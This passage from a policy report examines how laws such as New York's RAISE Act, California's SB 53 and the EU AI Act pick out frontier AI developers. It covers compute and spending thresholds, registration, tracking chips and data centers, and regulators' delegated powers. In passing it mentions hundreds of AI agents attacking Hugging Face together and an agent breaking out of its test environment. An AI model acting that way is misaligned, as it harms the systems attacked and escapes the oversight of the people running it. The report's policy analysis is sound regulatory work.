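C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token), and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per active weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly four more, for a total of about six operations per active weight for each token.

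A model with 1 trillion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is slightly above the California and New York thresholds and twelve times the EU threshold.

The word "active" matters because many models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, even though the model was one of the most influential of its period.

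### Reinforcement learning, distillation and fine-tuning

The formula works well for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers in 2025 thought these later stages took 10–20% of the total, and many expected the share to grow.

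Where a model falls in that range can determine whether a law applies. A developer might use 8.5 × 10^25 operations on the first stage. If later training makes up 10% of the total, the total is 9.4 × 10^25, which is below New York's threshold. If it makes up 20%, the total is 1.06 × 10^26, which is above it. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present wording, counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" as well as the original run.

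A threshold based on training compute leaves some questions open. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a run that crashed and restarted, or an experimental technique that failed to improve the model. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing it does for customers might count as training. And if a model above the threshold designs a better architecture, the developer might use that architecture to train a powerful successor that stays below the threshold. Legislators can answer such questions, but different states may answer them differently, and a company near the threshold has a reason to pick the most convenient method of counting.

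Distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) trains on text written by a larger one (the teacher), is harder to deal with. Suppose a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this uses 10^25 operations. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on that text takes another 3 × 10^24. The student exceeds the EU's threshold only if the operations used to write the text are counted too. The introductory recitals of the EU's AI Act do count the generation of synthetic data. But a company that buys its training text from a rival's model may not know how large the teacher is, so it can't calculate the total.

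The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted distilled models as frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The March 2026 amendments removed distilled models from the definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. A company that distills its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because it developed the original model. But it has to report only incidents involving its frontier models, so the state might never learn of a serious accident with the distilled model.

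A careless definition of "developer" could cover thousands of companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, a threshold that very few companies reach.

New York's wording is less clear. It counts the original training run towards the 10^26 threshold, so a slightly modified frontier model is still a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The natural reading is that the company must use that computing power itself, which would exclude nearly everyone who fine-tunes, though the law doesn't say so explicitly.

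### How many models will pass the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028, 103–306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations and 45–148 with more than 10^26 (both 90% ranges). They also expect the number of models crossing each threshold to rise every year.

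A regulator might have to cover more developers as training costs fall. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Only a few companies would try at the 2024 price, but many more could afford to by 2029.

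A regulator deals with companies, so counting models overstates its workload. If each developer had five models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the forecast would imply between 9 and 30 developers, which a small office could handle. The forecast dates from early 2025. Cheaper computing since then could raise the count, while better algorithms could lower it by letting developers build capable models with fewer operations.

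David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised this problem in October 2026 about a draft federal bill that uses a threshold of 10^25. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Judging by Kumar and Manning's numbers, "most" is an exaggeration, but hundreds of models is still a lot for a law about the frontier. His objection is a good one if the duties are expensive, but much weaker if developers only have to give the state a name and a telephone number.

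Legislators have added a second test to try to limit how many developers are covered. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came to require both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, and New York's first version had a similar pair of tests. The cost floor would have excluded too many models, because once training at that scale cost $31 million, a model could meet the compute test and still not be covered. New York has since replaced the floor with California's revenue test for the heavier duties.

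Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning estimate that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would add a steady 14–16 models a year, which would suit an agency with a fixed budget. But developers would have to know the size of the largest run, which a rival may be keeping secret, and a model that was dangerous at the frontier doesn't become harmless because somebody trains a bigger one. Any fixed threshold will eventually need changing, and who may change it depends on legal powers.

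### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators should cover the large companies that build the most advanced models and stop trying to define which models are dangerous. Their sample wording would apply the law to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one.

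Some writers think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change once it is on sale. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution rather than to each product.

Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models that together could do more than a single large one, even though each used too little computing to pass a threshold. This argument seems stronger now that hundreds of agents have attacked Hugging Face together. Those agents ran on large models, but a law that applied to models individually would not cover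 a group of small ones.

Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic developer-level thresholds a month earlier. Their main example was DeepSeek, which built an influential model despite being small by the usual measures. OpenAI and Anthropic also had few employees for companies of their importance, while a threshold based on size might cover a giant retailer that was only experimenting with AI. This objection applies only partly to a threshold based on AI research spending, which is specific to the industry. Such a threshold would leave out the retailer, though it might also leave out DeepSeek.

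A spending test also becomes outdated, though less visibly than a compute test. On the projection above, $1 billion would have paid for about six training runs of 10^26 operations in 2024 and will pay for about 32 in 2029. The test would still cover few companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan want, but companies below the threshold could do more and more training. Officials would also need access to private companies' accounts, and a company that uses AI throughout its business has some freedom to decide which spending to label as AI research.

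For heavy duties such as outside audits, a high spending threshold seems better than a compute threshold alone, since it puts the cost on companies that can bear it. Registering takes so little effort that a register could use an either/or test, a form of trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. A company would register if it trained a model above 10^26 operations or if it spent a great deal on AI research. This would cover developers that train large models on small budgets as well as rich ones whose models are small.

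New York may move partway toward a spending test. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. Averaged over the three years, that is a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's annual figure. The new definition is partly meant to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released a product, which the current revenue test misses. Covered companies would have to tell the state every quarter how much of their AI research they have automated.

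### Four developers under four laws

The differences are easier to see by comparing Larkfield with three other invented companies.

Larkfield is a large laboratory with billions of dollars in revenue. It spends billions on research, and its best model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train.

Quillon is a start-up with no product and no revenue. It has spent $1.5 billion on frontier models in three years and is now training one with 2 × 10^26 operations for its own research.

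Meridai, based outside the US and the EU, publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download. Its largest model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. It has $200 million in revenue and has spent $600 million in three years.

Pagewell, a legal publisher with $800 million in revenue, took an open-weight model that somebody else had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It added 10^24 operations of its own to improve the model's legal research.

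| Company | EU AI Act | California and New York | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Yes, must notify the Commission | Yes, with the heavier duties | Yes |
| Quillon | Probably not until it plans to offer the model in the EU | Yes, but only the lighter duties | Yes |
| Meridai | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | No | No |
| Pagewell | No new notification, since its changes are far below a third | Probably not, but the wording is unclear | No |

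Quillon is the reason for the new bill. Under the present laws, it would have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework, submit summaries of its internal risks or appear on New York's register. If a rich parent company controlled Quillon, the parent's revenue would count too, because the law adds up affiliates' revenue. Minority investors usually don't control a company, so their wealth usually doesn't count. The law counts only revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if Quillon launched a hugely successful product in February, it wouldn't become a large developer until the following January.

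Meridai is covered only in Europe, where developers that publish their models' weights must still follow the rules on systemic risk. If its next model were trained with more than 10^26 operations, New York's law would arguably apply as soon as anyone ran the model in the state, because the law covers frontier models that operate even partly there. Meridai couldn't prevent that once the weights were public. But New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American offices or assets, and no regulator can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

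Whether Pagewell is covered depends on how New York's office interprets the definition of a frontier developer. If Pagewell qualifies, its revenue would make it a large frontier developer, and it would have to write quarterly risk summaries about a model it had barely altered. The office has the power to adopt rules, and a short rule would settle the question.

### New York's register

New York opened its AI safety registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, runs the portal. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce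 RAISE Act* (2026)).

A large developer registers by filing a disclosure statement that lists every name under which it does business, the address of its headquarters, and the addresses of all its offices in New York State. The statement also names three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for answering questions from DIGIT and other parts of government.

A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years, while a public company must list only owners of 50% or more, which few public companies have. A developer that goes public therefore tells the state much less about who owns it, though other filings may provide this information.

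Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed, but not their contacts. Journalists and rivals can then point out who is missing, which gives some protection against the non-disclosure that Wright and colleagues found among New York City's employers. This check works better for revenue than for training compute, because outsiders often know roughly how much a company earns.

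The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest large developer. The attorney general might be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation, as for a missing risk summary, since the statement also seems to be a document that developers must transmit. Registered companies also share the cost of running the office. If eight companies equally split a hypothetical cost of $4 million a year, each would pay $500,000, so a company might save more by not registering than it would lose in daily fines. The office can also recover the unpaid share, but a legislature that wanted to include small developers would need to charge them less.

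The statute doesn't require any technical information in the statement, but it lets DIGIT decide what else the form must contain, so DIGIT could ask for the size of the largest training run. It could also ask where the company trains its models, since the statute requires the addresses of offices, not data centers.

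## Locating the chips and data centers

If New York's DIGIT office asked Larkfield where it trains its models, officials could check the answer more easily than most of what developers tell them. Training a top model takes thousands of specialized chips, which fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a small city. The finished model, however, is software that anyone with the files can copy. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top openly published models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

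The chips also come from very few factories. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. Barnett thinks governments could track newly made chips much more easily than chips already sold and dispersed.

Knowing where the chips are would help a government enforce almost any later rule on training, because inspectors need to know which sites to visit. It would also help officials check the training compute that developers report, since a company can't have done more computing than its chips allow.

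### How much hardware 10^26 operations take

The length of a training run depends on how many chips the developer uses and how much useful work each one does:

days = operations ÷ (chips × useful operations per second per chip × 86,400)

Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can in theory do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that most frontier training runs seem to use. During training, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve a fifth of their theoretical speed, 30,000 of them running without a break would need about 96 days to do 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts, all 30,000 would use about 40 megawatts (MW).

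Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* gives the power of the largest sites and their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. At Colossus 2 in Memphis and Stargate Abilene in Texas, each H100-equivalent uses 0.8–0.85 kilowatts. Nvidia's B300, which by January 2026 brought in most of the company's AI revenue, does roughly the work of two and a half H100s. The table assumes that newer chips also achieve a fifth of their theoretical speed.

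| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Power for the computers | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 H100s | 30,000 | 40 MW | 96 days |
| 12,000 newer chips | 30,000 | 25 MW | 96 days |
| 3,200 newer chips | 8,000 | 7 MW | 1 year |
| All of Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 2.6 days |

Cooling and other equipment add 20–50% to the power needed. A developer that achieved 40% of the theoretical speed would cut all the times in the table in half.

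The owner of Colossus 2 could pass the legal threshold of 10^26 operations in a few days, so knowing about the site is enough to tell that its owner belongs on a regulator's list. But a developer willing to train for much longer could pass the threshold with only 7 MW, which is easy to overlook. Mapping hardware is therefore a good way to find the developers training the very largest models, but a poor way to find everyone above the threshold.

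### Chip sales and exports

The simplest approach is to ask the sellers. They rarely publish exact sales figures, so Epoch AI estimated the total from financial reports and analysts' figures. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts it at the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips, which draw more than 10 gigawatts (GW) of power. A government could require the sellers to provide their actual records.

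Those records name the first buyer, who may not end up with the chips. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has found it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling because it has so few resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. US export records also reveal little about chips that stay in the United States, where most of the largest known data centers are.

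A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported high-end chips to have security features, such as regular check-ins with a server to confirm where they are. An amendment submitted in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to write the final rule, which could require a report when the checks fail. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, says they would reveal a chip's approximate region but nothing about the models it trains. That is reassuring for owners worried about spying, but it also means a regulator can't learn much about AI development from location checks.

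### Grid applications and permits

A company that wants to build a large data center usually has to apply well in advance to a grid operator for power and to local officials for permission to build. Most data centers have diesel generators for emergencies, so the company normally needs an air quality permit too. The permit application may list the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner.

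Grid applications arrive early, but many of the projects never get built. In New York, the queue of large users waiting for a connection grew from 6 projects needing about 1 GW in 2022 to 48 needing about 12 GW at the end of 2025, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Those 12 GW equal about three-fifths of the total power capacity of the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, so a regulator who treated every application as a future AI site would be badly misled. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports on special electricity rates and other measures meant to weed out speculative projects. These would make the queue a better forecast, but a site with its own gas turbines may start running before it has a grid connection.

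New York is already studying data centers closely, mostly for reasons other than monitoring AI. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for certain data centers above 50 MW while agencies considered new standards, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A state commission then proposed an environmental review covering electricity customers, water supplies, air quality, noise and public health (*New York data center review will examine utility costs*, 2026). Officials will learn a lot about where the buildings are and how much power they use, but probably little about what the chips inside are doing. The pause also wouldn't apply to the 25 MW site in the table, which is too small.

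Accounts differ on whether New York added a reporting duty for data centers in September. Hallum (2026), in *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*, describes Hochul's September 21 announcement as imposing new transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements on "data center developers and operators". But WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) lists only the duties that the RAISE Act places on large AI developers. The statute supports WRFA's account. A company that only owns a data center and rents it to Larkfield therefore seems to have no obligations to DIGIT.

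### Mapping data centers from space

Epoch AI has shown that outsiders can learn a lot about AI data centers without legal powers. Its public database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By early December 2026 it covered 96 sites, with a total of 15.1 GW of power for computers.

The researchers find sites through news, company announcements, permits and satellite images. They look for a substation, rows of backup generators and extensive cooling equipment, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

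To estimate a site's power, they count the cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the steps:

power for computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computers ÷ power per chip, including its share of other equipment

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. They used their model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document.

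In 80% of cases, the estimate of a site's computer power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW probably has between about 71 and 140 MW. The estimates look more accurate when compared with other evidence, at 77% to 118% of the reference values, but the researchers had used those same values to adjust the model. They once estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an impossible 1.5 GW because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

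A site's chip count is less certain than its power use, because researchers often have to guess which chips it uses. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana uses about 10% more power than Colossus 2 but has about 26% less computing capacity, so ranking the two by electricity use would give the wrong order for computing capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30–79%. That is impressive for a private group, but at least a fifth is probably missing. Much of the missing capacity may be in sites under 100 MW, which attract less news coverage, or in countries that publish few permits. Images still help in those countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes a study which estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

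A government could combine these methods with its power to demand floor plans and purchase records. It would need trained analysts, since Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. It would also have to keep the map current, because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Still, free satellite images show land clearing, so officials watching for very large sites can get many months of warning before anyone trains a model there.

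### Energy reports

Data center owners increasingly have to report their electricity use to governments. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires yearly reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, except those used only for defense or civil protection. That threshold is low enough to include the 7 MW site.

In the US, Pennsylvania now requires data centers to report their energy use yearly, and the state will also get more information about the regional grid operator's demand forecasts (DiGangi 2026, *Pennsylvania data centers face increased oversight under new law*). New Jersey requires data centers to report their energy and water use twice a year (Callahan 2026, *NJ data centers will have to report energy, water use*).

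These reports can help officials find unmapped sites, but yearly totals are too coarse to reveal a training run. A site with 100 MW of computers running at 70% of capacity uses about 613,000 megawatt-hours a year. Training a model with 10^26 operations on newer chips takes about 58,000 megawatt-hours, or 9% of that, and a busy year for the company's chatbot could easily add as much. Hourly figures would be more informative, but owners may object that rivals could learn from them.

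### Cloud companies' customer checks

Many developers rent their chips, so a data center's owner may know nothing about the model inside but knows who pays the bill. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* describes the proposal, which also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services.

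A cloud company would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that it knew could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Awareness that this was highly probable would have counted as knowledge, so a company couldn't have avoided the duty by deliberately not looking (Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*).

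Officials could learn from these checks who is using the chips, which satellite images can't show. But the checks would not cover American customers or developers that own their chips. If a customer split a run between several cloud companies, each company would see only its own part. A front company could also pass a careless identity check, as the Huawei case suggests.

A customer abroad can use American chips over the internet without anyone shipping them, and BIS doesn't treat this as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill 369–22 that would let BIS regulate this remote access and require licenses for it (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). License applications would give officials another record of who is renting chips, though again only for foreign users.

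### The 2023 order and its compulsory survey

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Developers of powerful models also had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and safety test results.

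The department could require companies to answer under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defense. On January 26, 2024, less than three months after the order, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS could act quickly because Congress had already granted the power. However, it could survey only the companies it already knew about.

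In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). Each company would have told BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing new to report would only have had to confirm this, and could have stopped confirming after seven quarters.

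BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If it covered 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or some eight weeks of one person's work, which is a small burden for companies that spend billions on chips.

The cluster threshold corresponds to about 50,000 H100s. Someone with 30,000 could have trained a model with 10^26 operations in 96 days without reporting the cluster, but would have had to report the training run. The two reporting requirements therefore covered some of each other's gaps. With newer chips, a site with about 42 MW of computers would pass the cluster threshold, so the threshold would now apply to far more owners than BIS had in mind. BIS had planned to update the thresholds as the technology changed.

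President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), while the rule was still a proposal. Baker McKenzie's *United States* lists the reporting requirement among the changes expected to affect private companies significantly. In another order on January 23, Trump told his advisers to look for actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*).

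Some of the groundwork remained after the revocation. The government still had the answers to its 2024 survey, though data centers have since become much larger. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order a similar survey without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the act in force. The proposed customer checks for cloud companies rested partly on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021 at the end of his first term. But the revocation came after only fifteen months and ended the plan for regular reports before any had begun.

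### What a location leaves out

Even an official who knew the location of every chip and data center would not know whether a site was training a new model or serving an old one to customers. The same chips can do both. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to distinguish, because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers. Barnett suggests monitoring the chips to tell training from ordinary use, but warns that developers might find ways to defeat the monitoring.

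The map often doesn't show which developer uses a site, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Even when a tenant's name is public, outsiders may not know what share of the chips it uses. A regulator checking Larkfield's training compute would need to know how many chips the developer had used at each site, and for how long. The regulator could collect this information through a register and check it against the landlords' records.

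Some developers may also train one model at several sites. Epoch AI counts buildings within roughly 10 km of each other as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. The proposed federal rule instead defined a cluster by its network, which had to carry more than 300 gigabits a second. Satellite images can't show which buildings the rule would have counted as one cluster.

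Splitting a training run across several sites makes each site less conspicuous. Five 5 MW sites could together match the 25 MW site in the table if their chips worked as efficiently as chips in one place. Slow connections between sites usually make that difficult, but Barnett expects that better methods could let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small to attract attention. Governments could monitor smaller clusters, but they would then have to watch many more owners. They could also ask internet providers to look for unusual transfers between sites, though a skilled developer might disguise them.

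## Legal powers that let a disclosure law be tightened without a new one

If Barnett is right that developers will learn to train dangerous models on ever smaller clusters, a threshold of 10^26 operations will gradually miss models that legislators wanted to cover, and somebody will have to lower it. Only the legislature can do that in California and New York, while officials in the EU and South Korea can do it under delegated powers.

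### From giving advice to withdrawing a model

The weakest arrangement is a duty to recommend changes. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This regularly puts the question before legislators, but they can ignore the advice, so it isn't really delegated power.

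| Power | Who holds it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changes | California's Department of Technology; New York's DIGIT office | Proposing new definitions to the legislature |
| Adjust a number | European Commission; South Korea's government | Moving a compute threshold |
| Add reporting duties | DIGIT; European Commission, for technical documentation | Asking companies for more information |
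| Order tests or restrict a model | European Commission; US Commerce Department, through export controls | Examining a model, demanding fixes, stopping its distribution |

The ranking is rough. Cutting a compute threshold to a tenth could bring many new companies under a law, which might matter more than requiring an extra form from the few it already covers. The effect of a lower threshold also depends on which duties the threshold triggers. In New York, it would mostly mean more disclosure, while in the EU it would require more developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models.

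### New York's two sentences

Two sentences of the RAISE Act give DIGIT the power to add reporting duties. The New York State Legislature's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) gives the current wording. The first sentence authorizes the office to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. Under the second, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency.

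Permission to consider a requirement probably includes permission to impose it, because an office doesn't need a statute's permission to consider something, and the sentence is in a section on rulemaking. A company could still argue otherwise, and the legislature could have prevented that argument by writing "may adopt".

The statute's examples include information about what happens after a critical safety incident. Developers' follow-up reports are currently optional, so DIGIT could use this power to require a final report on the causes, as the EU's code does. The list of examples isn't exhaustive, so DIGIT could probably go further. It can't change the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, which may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it could try to require a separate short report whenever an agent breaks out of its test environment. Developers would object that the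 legislature chose a narrow definition on purpose. But a power to require additional reporting would add little if it covered only events that developers already have to report.

DIGIT might also be able to ask large developers how much of their AI research they have automated. The RAISE Act 2.0 bill would make reporting this a statutory duty, but DIGIT may not have to wait for the bill to pass. New York agencies normally give the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so reporting under a new rule could start within months.

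Under the New York State Senate's text, the attorney general can seek the million-dollar penalties only from large developers. Quillon, the start-up with no revenue, would have to follow a new reporting rule but wouldn't face those penalties for ignoring it.

Another provision lets DIGIT designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is about as strict as New York's own incident-reporting duty, or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard and send New York copies of its reports. If it fails to meet that standard, it breaks New York law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding, but only on companies that chose to follow it, and few would choose anything much stricter than the state's duty.

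DIGIT can also share its reports outside New York, because its sharing power covers "other governmental entities" in general. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry the reports securely between states. The platform suits DIGIT, which is part of a financial regulator. A state with no reporting law could then learn of a serious incident, and a state with stronger powers could act on it.

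The weak point in sharing information with another state's agency is confidentiality, because that agency has to follow its own state's public records law, not New York's. DIGIT would need to check each recipient's law before sending anything sensitive. Otherwise, developers might write vaguer reports.

### What the European Commission can change

Under *Article 51*, the European Commission "shall" amend the AI Act's compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of such advances. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. More efficient hardware lets more companies pass any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the law should cover only the most advanced models. The Commission has said the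 threshold is meant to single out those models, so it might find an increase easier to defend than a cut. It has also said that it could add further thresholds.

The Commission can already designate a single model below the threshold. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also lets it amend the criteria it uses to do so.

Article 53 lets the Commission set out how developers must measure the computing they report in their technical documentation. The Commission could use this power to settle some of the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about counting, such as how to treat a run that crashed and restarted. It can also change the lists of what the documentation must contain.

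The strongest powers in the EU AI Act are in Articles 91 to 93. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce that risk. The article also lets it restrict the model's distribution, or withdraw or recall the model. The argument for monitoring depends on regulators having a legal basis to act on the information they collect, and these articles already give the EU much of that basis.

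### Halving a threshold in three places

South Korea's AI law leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26, so the government can change the threshold without a vote in the National Assembly.

| | European Union | South Korea | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 | 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 |
| Who decides | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Cabinet and president | Legislature and governor |
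| Main steps | Draft, consult national experts, adopt, wait for objections | Draft, public notice, legal review, cabinet approval | Bill, votes in both chambers, signature, start date |
| Plausible time | 7–10 months | 3–4 months | 3 months to 2 years |

The times are estimates. The EU estimate is based on an assumed four months of drafting and consultation. Article 97 then gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. South Korea normally allows at least 40 days for public comment on a decree.

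The time New York would need to tighten its law could vary widely because so much depends on politics. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and its duties start in January 2027. But a rewritten version became law about three months after the governor signed the original in December 2025, because she had already agreed on the changes with legislative leaders. DIGIT's first official chance to recommend a new threshold is its report due in January 2028, though any legislator could propose one sooner.

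If New York halved its threshold, its law would cover Meridai, whose largest model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, provided anyone ran the model in the state. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so it would still fall below the EU's threshold if that were halved.

A single cut also wouldn't last long. If better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, then:

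months of progress that halving offsets = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

At the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, a factor of 3 a year, halving the threshold offsets less than eight months of progress. At the high end, a factor of 60 a year, it offsets two months. The EU might therefore need another change by the time it finished the first. A legislature worried about this could write a schedule into the statute that lowers the threshold every year unless officials stop it, but the law would then cover more and more companies.

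The Commission's power saves less time than it seems to if the alternative is an uncontroversial amendment. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed amending the AI Act. The amendment took effect a little over eight months later, on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. That is about as long as a delegated change is estimated to take.

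But that amendment postponed many duties, and legislators hurried because some of those duties would otherwise have begun in August. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A stricter threshold that developers opposed would probably take longer than the postponement did. If the Commission set that threshold under delegated power, opponents would need a majority of all members of Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council, to block it. Delegated power therefore saves the most time when a change is controversial.

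### What New York's office can't do by rule

None of this would let DIGIT limit how much computing power a developer uses, even if it called the limit a reporting rule. RAISE Act 2.0 proposes such limits, and its sponsors needed a new bill because the present act is about publishing, reporting and registering, and a limit on computing is a different kind of duty.

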